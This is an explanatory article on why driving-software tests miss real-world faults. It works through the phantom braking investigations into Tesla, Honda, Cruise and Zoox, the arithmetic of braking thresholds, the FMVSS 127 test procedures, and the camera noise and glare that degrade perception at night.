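# Sim-to-real failures in autonomous driving: phantom braking, low light and unusual obstacles

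## How driving systems are built, tested and released

Phantom braking occurs when a car's driving software brakes for a hazard that does not exist or does not call for braking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, describes the typical complaint about Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y in *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Drivers report that while software is controlling the car's speed at highway speeds, the car loses 10 to 20 miles per hour in one to three seconds with no vehicle visible ahead in the lane. Tesla had already sold these cars, so the software had passed whatever checks the company makes before a release.

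The checks may have revealed this fault and Tesla may have judged it tolerable, but the complaints alone are not enough to establish that. If the checks missed it, there are three possible explanations, which people often confuse. The simulator may have differed from the real road in an important way. The tests may never have included the situation. Or the software may have detected the situation correctly but responded wrongly, which more realistic simulated images would not fix. The same question of why checks did not reveal a fault arises when driving software makes errors in darkness and glare, and when it responds wrongly to unusual obstacles.

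### Who is driving

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver remains responsible. An automated driving system does the whole driving task, within set conditions, with no human driver responsible. The industry uses six finer levels, which the engineering standards body SAE International defines in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 has no automation. At Level 1 the software handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At both levels the driver is fully responsible, according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must stay available to take over on request. Level 4 needs no such person inside a limited service area, and Level 5 would drive anywhere.

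The distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 depends on who has the role of driver and has little to do with how well the system drives. According to the SAE chart reprinted in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a person using a Level 2 system is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. SAE International adds that a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver and is merely neglecting it. A system that handles an hour of traffic without help can therefore still be classed as driver assistance. Every function in the Tesla investigation is driver assistance, including the one Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving.

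Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that brakes hard when it predicts an imminent collision. SAE International excludes it from the levels of driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment. NHTSA also excluded it from the Tesla case. In those cars, it stays on standby whether or not the driver has switched on the other functions, and it gives an audible and visual warning when it acts.

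Responsibility for driving matters in testing because it determines who catches the system's errors. The Tesla drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. A company that sells driver assistance can rely on drivers to make such corrections, and can let its customers use the system on many kinds of roads. A company that runs cars with nobody at the wheel has no driver to correct errors, so it must restrict where the cars go. Engineers call this restriction an operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather, hours and areas for which the maker intends the system. For example, the European Commission defines automated valet parking as a parking feature that works within such a domain, which might be a single garage at walking pace.

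### From a signal to the brakes

In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour) on an empty highway, and a bridge casts a shadow across the lane 130 metres ahead. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any maker's software. The camera produces a grid of brightness values many times a second. A radar, if the car has one, produces a list of echoes, each with a distance, a direction and a closing speed. Software has to infer from these numbers whether a truck or a shadow is ahead.

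This inference is called perception. A neural network, trained on images in which people have marked the objects, turns the signal into a list of objects, giving each one's type, position, speed and a confidence score. The software drops objects that score below a threshold and links the rest from frame to frame, so that an error in a single frame does not count. If the dark band looks enough like the side of a stationary truck to clear the threshold for several frames in a row, the list will contain a false positive, a report of a hazard that is not there. A false negative is a failure to report a hazard that is there, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night whom the network scores too low to keep.

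Next, the software predicts one or more likely paths for each object on the list. For a stationary truck, the most likely prediction is that it stays put. The planner then compares possible paths for the car, weighing the risk of collision against comfort, traffic law and progress. If the car cannot steer around the truck, it has to stop before reaching it. Stopping from speed *v* within distance *d* takes a constant deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*), here 900/260, or about 3.5 metres per second squared, roughly a third of gravity. Finally, the control software converts this deceleration into brake pressure or, in an electric car, drag from the motor.

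Two seconds later the car is close enough for the band to look like a shadow. The truck drops off the list and the planner lets the car speed up again, but by then it has slowed by about 7 metres per second, or 15 miles per hour. That is in the middle of the range that Tesla drivers reported. This does not prove that their cars worked this way, but it shows that one wrong entry in the list is enough to cause this kind of braking, even when every later step works as its engineers intended. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop and test automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries. Participants considered perception especially hard to test, in part because its errors pass on to planning and control.

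The same sudden braking can also originate in prediction or planning. Perception may correctly detect a car waiting at a side road, but prediction may wrongly forecast that it will pull out. Or perception and prediction may both be right about a plastic bag blowing across the lane, and the planner may brake anyway. These faults feel the same to the driver but need different fixes, and a better camera would not prevent the braking for the plastic bag.

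Some newer systems, called end-to-end learned systems, replace the separate steps with a single neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or the steering and braking commands themselves. Engineers train it largely on recordings of human driving, adjusting the whole network at once until its output is close to what the drivers did. The network may also output a list of objects for display or checking, but its braking need not depend on that list, so phantom braking can occur without a false detection. For example, the network may have learned to associate a dark band across the road with slowing down.

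Engineers can test a separate planner by giving it a list of objects, with no images. An end-to-end network needs the full sensor signal, so any flaw in simulated images can affect the whole system. A chief engineer at a Chinese carmaker told Song and colleagues that simple models of objects can often represent the world well enough for a traditional rule-based system, while learned systems increasingly depend on large amounts of sensor data. Regulators have not yet decided what to require of end-to-end systems. A United Nations working group has them on its agenda for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

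### The path to release

There is no standard route from finished software to the customer's car. Song and colleagues found that companies plan their tests around the function, the data they have and the maturity of the software, and return to earlier kinds of test as the software changes. The researchers interviewed only nine people, recruited seven of them through existing contacts, and did not observe the work itself. Still, nearly all the interviewees described the same range of tests, roughly from cheap, artificial ones to expensive, real-world ones.

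In the cheapest kind of test, log replay, engineers run new software on sensor data from earlier drives and compare its output with what people have marked in the recording. The data is real, including any dirt on the lens, and engineers can repeat the test exactly for every new version. But the recording does not change in response to the software. If the new software brakes for the shadow, the images continue as though the car had kept its speed, and after two seconds they show the road from a point 7 metres ahead of where the car would be. Engineers can use log replay to catch the false positive, but not to see how the braking would affect the driver behind.

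In a software-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs in a fully simulated world, where braking slows the simulated car and the traffic behind has to respond. Engineers can run huge numbers of scenarios, including some too dangerous to stage. They use simulation heavily for edge cases, which are rare situations at or beyond the limits of what they designed and tested the system for, such as a sofa sliding off a pickup truck in the next lane. However, someone has to think of each edge case or find it in road data before it can be simulated. Simulated sensors, materials and reflections also differ from real ones, which is a large part of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding real situation.

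How much the sim-to-real gap matters depends on the purpose of the test. Song and colleagues' interviewees thought that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be useless for testing perception. In the bridge shadow example, a simulator that gives the planner a correct list of objects will report an empty road, and the car will drive through without braking. That result would be correct for the planner, but the test would miss the fault, which is in perception.

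Many companies then test with real hardware before driving on real roads. They feed simulated signals to the car's actual computer, or run a vehicle-in-the-loop test, in which a real vehicle moves while engineers simulate its sensor input. These tests expose delays and hardware failures that software-only tests cannot. They can also reveal a less obvious problem raised by a senior engineer at a British technology company. Once engineers have converted and compressed a neural network to fit the vehicle's computer, it may behave differently from the version that passed in the data centre.

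A closed track adds real sensors and a whole moving vehicle, under conditions that testers control. They can push a dummy pedestrian into the car's path at the same speed twenty times. Track tests are much better at finding false negatives, where the car fails to brake for an obstacle, than false positives, where it brakes for nothing. Checking for false positives requires a lot of clear road, with all kinds of light, road surfaces and bridges, and a test track has only a few kilometres of it. Testers can reproduce a known trigger, such as a steel plate in the road, but not triggers they haven't yet identified.

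In tests on public roads, the complete system meets situations that no one wrote into a simulation, while a trained safety driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over. Once the driver steps in, engineers often have to work out afterwards whether the car would have recovered without help. Faults also do not always recur when engineers look for them. Tesla owners reported braking without warning, at random, and often repeatedly in one drive, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the notice that opened the investigation. A system tester at a Chinese carmaker told Song and colleagues about intermittent critical failures that are hard to reproduce under identical conditions, and none of the nine interviewees knew an effective general remedy. Another interviewee complained that it is difficult to get complete logs from vehicles in other regions, which engineers need to diagnose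 faults.

A pilot zone is the limited area and conditions in which a system runs before wider release. For an automated driving system, this is commonly where the company first removes the safety driver and learns how the cars perform in daily service with passengers and no one to take over. Makers of driver-assistance systems take a smaller step. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is starting its MB.Drive Assist Pro in the United States with an early-access programme in selected California cities in December 2026. In either case, the pilot covers only the streets and weather of its zone.

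Developers have to decide when a system has been tested enough. The interviewees mentioned requirements fixed in advance, collision counts, scenario coverage and mileage targets for each phase of a release. They also mentioned engineering experience, where the line between sufficient and insufficient testing was unclear. Two said that limited time and equipment can restrict coverage or lead a team to accept known limitations. A system analyst in Sweden found it hard to say how much road data would show that a system is mature. Passing the tests therefore has some value, but it shows only that the software met the criteria its makers chose, in the situations they chose.

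Broad release means operation by a large fleet or by ordinary customers, across many places and conditions. It also serves as a test, because the software is running on something close to the full range of roads for the first time, and regulators have begun to write rules that reflect this. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. Makers must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and must then monitor and report how the vehicles perform after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Their virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a late proposal that would also require makers to document the limitations of each set of simulation tools.

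The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the drafts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, monitoring in service, and the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). These rules are for automated driving systems, whereas the Teslas were driver-assistance cars. A run of complaints from Tesla owners, beginning in November 2021, led NHTSA to investigate.

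## Phantom braking and the trade-off behind it

The Tesla owners complained that their cars suddenly slowed down on a clear road. Whether a case counts as phantom braking depends on what the software was braking for, which the driver usually cannot find out.

### What counts as phantom braking

The clearest case of phantom braking is when the software mistakes a bridge's shadow for a truck, because there is nothing to hit. Braking hard for a plastic bag is also phantom braking, because a car can drive through the bag without harm. So is braking for a steel plate over a trench in the lane. The plate can return a strong radar echo, but road crews put it there for cars to drive over.

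Braking for a truck in the next lane is harder to classify. If the truck is drifting over the line, the hazard is real, even if the truck then straightens up. If the truck is keeping to its lane and the software has misjudged its position by half a metre, the braking is phantom. The classification depends on what is happening on the road when the car brakes, not on whether a collision follows, because otherwise every collision the car avoided by braking would count as a false alarm.

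Braking caused by a wrong speed limit in the map falls outside the definition. If the map gives 45 miles per hour for a stretch of highway where the limit is 65, the car slows sharply. The driver may well report phantom braking, but the software is following the wrong limit and has not reported any hazard. In the Tesla case, NHTSA described the alleged defect more broadly, as "an unexpected and unrequested vehicle deceleration". Its complaint counts may therefore include some map errors, which better perception would not fix.

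Drivers may also complain about braking that was justified. For example, a car can slow because its radar has detected hard braking two vehicles ahead, which the driver cannot see. NHTSA does not verify the complaints it receives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla 'phantom braking' issue is focus of federal safety probe*. A complaint shows that the braking surprised someone, but the car's recordings are often needed to determine whether the braking was a mistake.

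The same article described the Tesla fault as a glitch in the cars' forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. But NHTSA left that function out of the case and says the fault does not occur when driver assistance is off. Automatic emergency braking can also brake by mistake, which NHTSA calls inadvertent activation, and these mistakes tend to be more violent because the system brakes harder.

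### The braking threshold

No perception system can tell a shadow from a truck with certainty at 130 metres, the distance in the earlier example. Engineers therefore have to decide how probable a hazard must be before the car brakes, and in principle they can work this out from how much harm each kind of error does.

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real. Braking for nothing has a cost, C_false, which includes the fright, the lost time and the chance that someone runs into the back of the car. Failing to brake for a real hazard costs C_miss, mostly the harm done in the collision. If correct decisions cost nothing, braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

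(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a hazard is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake for anything with more than a 1% chance of being real, even though about 99 in 100 objects just above that threshold will turn out to be nothing. The harm from each mistake also varies from moment to moment. With a truck close behind, needless braking might be ten times as bad, which would raise the threshold to about 9%. Braking for a dark band on the road could therefore be justified when the car is alone but unjustified for the same band with the truck behind it.

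Gentle braking does less harm than hard braking if the hazard is false, so a planner can slow the car slightly while it waits for a clearer view. But waiting makes a real hazard harder to avoid. The car in the earlier example needed a deceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared. If it keeps its speed for one more second, it has 100 metres left and needs 4.5 metres per second squared. After two seconds it needs 6.4, and after three it needs 11, which is more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver on a dry road. This is one reason phantom braking is a particular problem at highway speeds, where the software has to decide whether to brake while the object is still far away and small in the image.

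The formula also assumes that *p* is accurate, but a neural network's confidence score can differ from the true probability. For example, only 70% of the objects it scores at 0.9 may be real. Engineers can correct the scores using recorded drives, but a correction that works on those roads may fail on others.

Raising the threshold prevents some phantom braking but makes the system miss some real hazards, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, the system needs better evidence, such as a sharper image or a second sensor that fails in different conditions.

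If real hazards are rare enough, even a very accurate system will brake falsely more often than correctly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car meets one real hazard per 10,000 miles that calls for hard braking. Its software detects 99% of these hazards but also produces one false trigger per 1,000 miles. Over 10,000 miles, the car will brake correctly 0.99 times on average and falsely 10 times, so about 91% of its hard braking events (10/10.99) will be false.

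At 60 miles per hour, driving 1,000 miles takes nearly 17 hours. If this software reassesses the road ten times a second, it makes 600,000 assessments in that time, and only one of them causes a false trigger. Even if it detected every real hazard, 91% of its triggers would still be false. Cutting false triggers to one per 10,000 miles would lower that share to about half.

The threshold isn't necessarily too low just because 91% of triggers are false. On average, a trigger has a 9% chance of being real, so by the formula above, braking for them is worthwhile if a miss is more than about ten times as harmful as a false alarm. But some triggers will be much weaker than average, and engineers may be right to discard those.

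A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would experience one needless braking every month and roughly one useful one a year. Drivers may then switch the function off, and a full estimate of C_false would have to include that effect. One Tesla owner told the Inquirer's reporter that his Model Y had slowed from around 70 to 40 miles per hour with no visible hazard roughly eight times since June 2021, and that he had stopped using cruise control on his monthly drives to Philadelphia.

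### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA opened case PE22002 on 16 February 2022 as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. The case covered an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, and the agency had counted 354 complaints over nine months. By the time NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, the number of cars covered had grown to 695,000, presumably because Tesla was still building 2022 models when the case opened. NHTSA had by then received 1,182 complaints, while Tesla had 25,731 reports in its own records, more than twenty times as many. After removing duplicates, the agency counted 25,900 reports across the two sets.

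NHTSA lists no crashes, injuries or deaths among them. The Inquirer had mentioned at least one injury report among the early Tesla complaints, but some of those concerned other models.

The typical complaint is that the car loses 10 to 20 miles per hour in one to three seconds, which covers a wide range of braking. Losing 10 miles per hour over three seconds is a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, or 0.15 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Passengers would notice it, but it is not violent. Losing 20 miles per hour in one second is 8.9 metres per second squared, or 0.91 g, which is close to a full emergency stop. The middle of the range, 15 miles per hour in two seconds, is 0.34 g.

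The main danger is being hit from behind. If the following driver reacts after a delay and then brakes exactly as the Tesla did, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. For a loss of 15 miles per hour (6.7 metres per second) and a delay of 1.5 seconds, that is 10 metres. At 30 metres per second, a driver keeping a two-second gap starts 60 metres back and ends up 50 metres back. A tailgater half a second behind starts 15 metres back and ends up 5 metres back, but would hit the Tesla after a delay of 2.5 seconds. Vehicles that brake less sharply need more room. If the Tesla loses 20 miles per hour in one second, and a truck behind it starts braking after 1.5 seconds and can manage only 4 metres per second squared, the truck closes by about 19 metres.

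Brief false braking is usually harmless but occasionally very dangerous, depending on who is behind. The Tesla drivers also reduced the danger by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA concluded that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision.

The cause is less clear, and the complaints probably involve more than one fault. Many owners described sunny, higher-speed roads with shadows across them, which suggests the cameras had mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. But about a third of the complaints the Washington Post analysed for the Inquirer's article involved two-lane roads or highways where, for example, a truck was approaching in the distance. An oncoming truck is a real object, so in those cases the software may have misjudged its position or path.

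Both patterns have led people to suspect Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly, and shadows produce no echo, so it can be used to check what the camera detects. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the transition, but this timing doesn't show that the transition was the cause. Radar also produces false alarms, for instance from bridges and metal plates, and Honda's experience shows that keeping radar doesn't eliminate the problem.

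Publicity makes the complaint counts hard to interpret. The Inquirer reported 34 complaints in 22 months, then 107 in the three months from November 2021, then about 250 in the two weeks after the Washington Post published an article on phantom braking in early February 2022. That is fewer than 2 a month, then about 36, then more than 500. The braking problem itself is unlikely to have grown fifteenfold in two weeks. The earlier rise is also hard to interpret, because it began days after Tesla recalled its Full Self-Driving software over a glitch that could cause phantom braking. NHTSA noted that complaints had coincided with a recall, news stories and the opening of its own investigation.

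The decline is just as hard to interpret. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted unexpected deceleration, but Insurance Journal (2022) put the number of complaints above 750 that August, more than double the February figure. Owners can report old events, so this increase does not show that the updates failed. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may explain much of the decline, but by then the problem was no longer news, and owners who had grown used to the braking had less reason to report it.

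NHTSA closed the case without a recall, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) also gives the drop in incidents as a reason. The agency said the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it reserved the right to act again. In terms of the threshold, NHTSA judged that C_false was low for these cars. It did not publish an estimate of how often they brake for nothing, or explain why Tesla's pre-release checks had not prevented the problem. The decision also does not settle whether a simulator could have reproduced those sunlit shadows.

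### Honda, Cruise and Zoox

Other makers' vehicles have had similar problems, in several cases with worse consequences. The crash counts below come from NHTSA's files. Those for Honda are allegations, while for Cruise and Zoox, two developers of driverless taxis, the agency determined that the vehicles had contributed to the crashes.

| Vehicles | What braked | Crashes | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
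| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | Driver assistance | None | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | Automatic emergency braking | 47 | Moved to the second stage in 2024 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–2022, and Passport, 2019–2023 | Automatic emergency braking | 3 | Second stage, pending in December 2025 |
| Cruise, 1,194 vehicles | Automated driving system | 10 | Closed in August 2024 after a recall |
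| Zoox, 258 vehicles | Automated driving system | 4 | Closed in March 2025 after a recall |

NHTSA began investigating the CR-V and Accord on 21 February 2022, five days after it opened the Tesla case, according to *Honda Engineering Analysis EA24002*, a CarComplaints.com page that reproduces the agency's summary. Owners reported sudden braking with no apparent obstruction ahead. By 2024 NHTSA had 1,294 complaints, about as many as it eventually received about the Teslas, but 31 of the Honda complaints alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Reports from Honda and other sources brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the second and more thorough stage of an investigation.

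The difference in crashes may arise because an emergency function brakes harder, though the two sets of complaints are not a controlled comparison. NHTSA's file lists both the camera and the radar among the components involved, so keeping radar does not rule out such complaints.

Honda replied that some customers possibly did not adequately understand the system and its limits. That could be true of some, but many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the fault or told them it was normal operation, and neither response shows that the braking was justified. Honda made the same argument about the Insight and the Passport. For those models, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 reports for an estimated 295,125 vehicles. In December 2025, the CarComplaints.com page *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* still listed the investigation as pending, with no recall.

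Cruise and Zoox log what their cars do, so NHTSA did not have to rely on owners' memories. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports that Cruise's software commanded hard braking 7,632 times. The agency selected these events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the figure is not a count of phantom braking. Four of the ten crashes injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists.

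The software's mistakes often involved traffic behind the car. Cruise explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) that its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from the rear. The software might mispredict the follower's path, or the sensors might lose precision because the follower was so close. The software might also respond wrongly to a perceived risk ahead that was unrelated to the follower. In each case, the car brakes when C_false is highest.

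Zoox's cars braked for people who were actually there. According to Zoox, one of its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it in Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes in San Francisco ran into another test vehicle. Claims Journal (2025) reports that one of the two faults Zoox corrected involved a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously" or wrongly anticipated a collision. Perfect simulator images would not have fixed this, because the software had detected the cyclist but responded too strongly.

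Both Zoox vehicles had a safety driver on board, as did the Cruise cars in the three crashes that prompted NHTSA's investigation. A safety driver can interrupt false braking, but may not have time when a motorcycle is a few metres behind.

Both companies fixed their software before they filed a software recall, in which a company formally reports a safety defect to the regulator and fixes it with an update. Zoox had updated every affected vehicle by 7 November 2024 and filed its recall the following March. Cruise told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but the agency still asked for a recall, based on updates that Cruise had already made. A low average rate would not have settled the matter, since a company may still be able to remove a rare fault. Cruise has since ceased operations, and its software no longer runs on public roads, according to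 ABC News' *NHTSA closes preliminary investigation into General Motors' Cruise robotaxis*.

### Two fatal stops on freeways

The Teslas in PE22002 slowed but kept moving. In October 2025, two 2020 Model 3s were stopped in freeway lanes when other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. At the end of August 2026, Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, linked the crashes to driver assistance, and other outlets picked up the story in September.

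Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* covers the crash on Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9.25 p.m. on 6 October. A truck clipped the stationary Tesla in the centre lane and pushed it into the side of another truck. The highway patrol did not know why the car had stopped. Lambert's (2026) *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* describes the crash in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, when a pickup hit the full width of the car's rear.

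Carmakers must report a crash to NHTSA if Level 2 driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact. In its reports on both crashes, Tesla listed the system as "Verified Engaged" and the car as stopped, with a speed of 0 miles per hour. Electrek matched the Florida report to the crash by city, model, month and time of day. The times agree to within minutes, so the match is very probably right.

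Tesla withheld the description of each crash, the software version and the field showing whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, all as confidential business information. It has recordings that could show when each car began to slow and what the software was responding to, but they are not public. The telemetry in the news reports is therefore only a few entries on a form, which do not show how long either car had been stationary or whether the system in use was Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

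False braking is one possible explanation. Electrek also mentions a medical emergency, with the system holding the car in place. The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026) adds another possibility. Full Self-Driving hands back control when a driver ignores warnings to pay attention, and if the driver still does not respond, the car makes a controlled stop. That can leave it stationary in a live lane even though the software worked as intended.

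False braking alone fits the evidence poorly. NHTSA found that the cars in PE22002 did not stop completely, and many of those complaints involved sunlight and shadows, while both fatal crashes happened at night. Stopping from 65 miles per hour at 0.34 g takes nearly nine seconds, and an alert driver would normally press the accelerator long before the car stopped. But false braking is still possible, because PE22002 did not cover 2020 cars, a false obstacle can persist, and a driver may be distracted or ill. Electrek concedes that it does not know whether driver assistance caused the Florida death. The reports establish that the system was engaged and the cars were stationary, but why they stopped remains unknown.

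A full stop is much more dangerous than a brief loss of speed. A vehicle travelling at 65 miles per hour closes on a stationary car at 29 metres per second, compared with less than 7 metres per second in the typical Tesla complaint. NHTSA found no crashes among the incidents it reviewed involving immobilised Cruise cars. But it also found that the risk depended heavily on where the car was and how easily others could see it, which makes a dark freeway about the worst place to stop.

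### What the US braking standard tests

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which directly addresses false braking. It would require all new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking for both vehicles ahead and pedestrians, along with a forward collision warning.

The standard contains two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives at 80 kilometres per hour (50 miles per hour) over a steel trench plate in its lane. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars. The car passes either test if automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g to any braking by the test driver. Automatic braking that slowed the car by 15 miles per hour in two seconds would fail, while braking that slowed it by 10 miles per hour in three seconds would pass.

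The night tests check for the opposite error, a missed pedestrian. In near darkness, roughly the light of a full moon, a dummy crosses the car's path, stands in it or moves along it. Testers use the low beams and then the high beams, at speeds of up to 65 kilometres per hour (40 miles per hour), and the car must stop without touching the dummy. These tests matter because a camera receives so little light from a pedestrian at night. They also add to an imbalance in the standard, since a car can fail in many scenarios by braking too late but in only two by braking unnecessarily. This gives manufacturers a reason to set the braking threshold low.

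The two false-activation tests cover very little of what happens on real roads. The steel plate and the parked cars are well-known triggers, and a maker can tune its software for both. The standard's test conditions exclude bridges and signs over the road, rain, fog and driving towards a low sun. No test includes a shadow across the lane or an oncoming truck on a bend.

The tests also cover very little distance. If each run covers 200 metres, a car that brakes falsely once per 1,000 miles of ordinary road would do so in about one in 8,000 runs, unless the plate or the parked cars themselves triggered the braking. The standard applies to automatic emergency braking, so even with more tests it would not cover the fault in PE22002, which NHTSA traced to the use of driver assistance.

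It is also uncertain when any of this will take effect. NHTSA set a compliance date of 1 September 2029 and gave small manufacturers another year. It amended the rule in November 2024, then postponed the amendments in January 2025 (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2025). In April 2026, the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) that litigation and a Trump administration freeze had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

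## What darkness and glare do to a car's sensors

A camera can miss a pedestrian at night because the pedestrian reflects too little light, or because of glare from a source such as an oncoming headlight. Glare also occurs on bright afternoons when the sun is low.

### Counting photons

Each pixel in a camera counts the photons, the smallest units of light, that reach it during an exposure. Photons arrive at random, so even a steady surface gives a slightly different count in every frame. If a pixel counts *N* photons on average, the count typically varies by about √*N*. The electronics add an error of their own, the read noise σ, when they turn the count into a number. Independent errors add as squares, so the total noise is √(*N* + σ²) and the signal-to-noise ratio is

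SNR = *N* / √(*N* + σ²).

With a read noise of 3, a sunlit road that gives 10,000 photons per pixel has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000/√10,009, or about 100. A dark coat at night that gives 25 photons has a ratio of 25/√34, or about 4.3. The camera's measurement is uncertain by 1% for the road and by nearly a quarter for the coat. Better electronics help only a little at this light level, because most of the noise is in the light itself. Removing the read noise altogether would raise the coat's ratio only to 5.

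A neural network can still detect the coat because it uses many pixels at once. Suppose the coat gives 25 photons per pixel and the road behind it gives 20. Between one coat pixel and one road pixel, the difference of 5 is smaller than the noise, which is about 8. Averaging over 100 pixels of each cuts the noise tenfold, so the coat stands out by about six times the noise. But if the pedestrian is twice as far away, the coat receives a quarter of the light from the headlights and covers a quarter as many pixels. It then stands out by only 1.2 times the noise, which makes detection close to a guess.

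The camera can collect more light with a longer exposure. Going from 5 to 30 milliseconds raises the coat's count from 25 to 150 and its ratio from 4.3 to about 12, but it also increases motion blur. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second and the camera has 26 pixels per degree, the image moves by about 3 pixels during the short exposure and 16 during the long one. A person half a metre wide, 20 metres away, is only about 37 pixels wide. The long exposure may be better on a straight road but worse at a junction, where cars turn and pedestrians cross.

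### Headlights, flare and flicker

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest things a camera can record in one exposure. If a pixel overflows at 10,000 photons and has a read noise of 3, its range is about 3,300 to 1. An oncoming headlight can be more than a million times as bright as a dark coat. An exposure long enough to show the coat turns the headlight into a white patch, while one short enough to capture the headlight loses the coat in the noise. Many car cameras combine long and short exposures to capture both, but anything that moves between the exposures appears in two places, which can leave a false edge in the image.

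Some of the headlight's light also scatters inside the lens and lands on pixels that should be dark, an effect called lens flare. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) lists manufacturing flaws and microscopic scratches from everyday use among its causes, and notes that coatings reduce flare but don't eliminate it. Suppose flare adds 1,000 photons to every pixel around the pedestrian. The coat and the road still differ by 5 photons, but the added light also varies randomly, so over 100 pixels the coat stands out by 1.1 times the noise instead of six. Software can subtract the flare's average brightness, but not its random variation. A low sun causes the same loss of contrast in daylight.

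LED lamps cause a different problem, because many of them switch on and off faster than people can see. If a traffic light is lit for 2 milliseconds in every 10 and a camera's exposure lasts 1 millisecond, 70% of frames will show the light as off. An exposure of 10 milliseconds or more always records some of its light. Flicker is worse by day, when exposures are short, though it can also affect the short exposures cameras use for bright lights at night.

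A processing chip usually turns the counts into a picture before they reach the network. Each pixel sits behind a colour filter and records only one colour, so the chip estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It then brightens dark areas, smooths out noise and sharpens edges. When one pixel has a high count by chance, the colour estimate spreads the error to its neighbours, and sharpening gives the resulting blotch an edge. This can make an empty road look textured. Stronger smoothing removes the blotches but may also remove the faint outline of the coat.

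### More misses and more false alarms

How darkness and glare affect braking depends on how they change the detector's scores. Suppose, with invented figures, that in daylight real pedestrians score 0.8 on average and empty patches of road score 0.2, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is three standard deviations from each average, so the detector misses about 0.1% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in about 0.1% of empty patches.

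At night, noise makes the pedestrians less distinct, and false texture makes the road look less empty. If the averages move to 0.7 and 0.3 and the standard deviation grows to 0.15, the two curves overlap much more. The same threshold now misses 9% of pedestrians and falsely reports 9% of empty patches. Raising it to 0.6 cuts the false reports to about 2% but increases the misses to 25%. No threshold restores the daytime performance. Software that links frames will remove some of these single-frame errors.

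If bad light lowers every score, however, the car will miss more pedestrians but brake falsely less often. Feldman and colleagues found low scores like these when they filmed a car with flashing emergency lights. They wanted to know why Teslas using Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented crashes.

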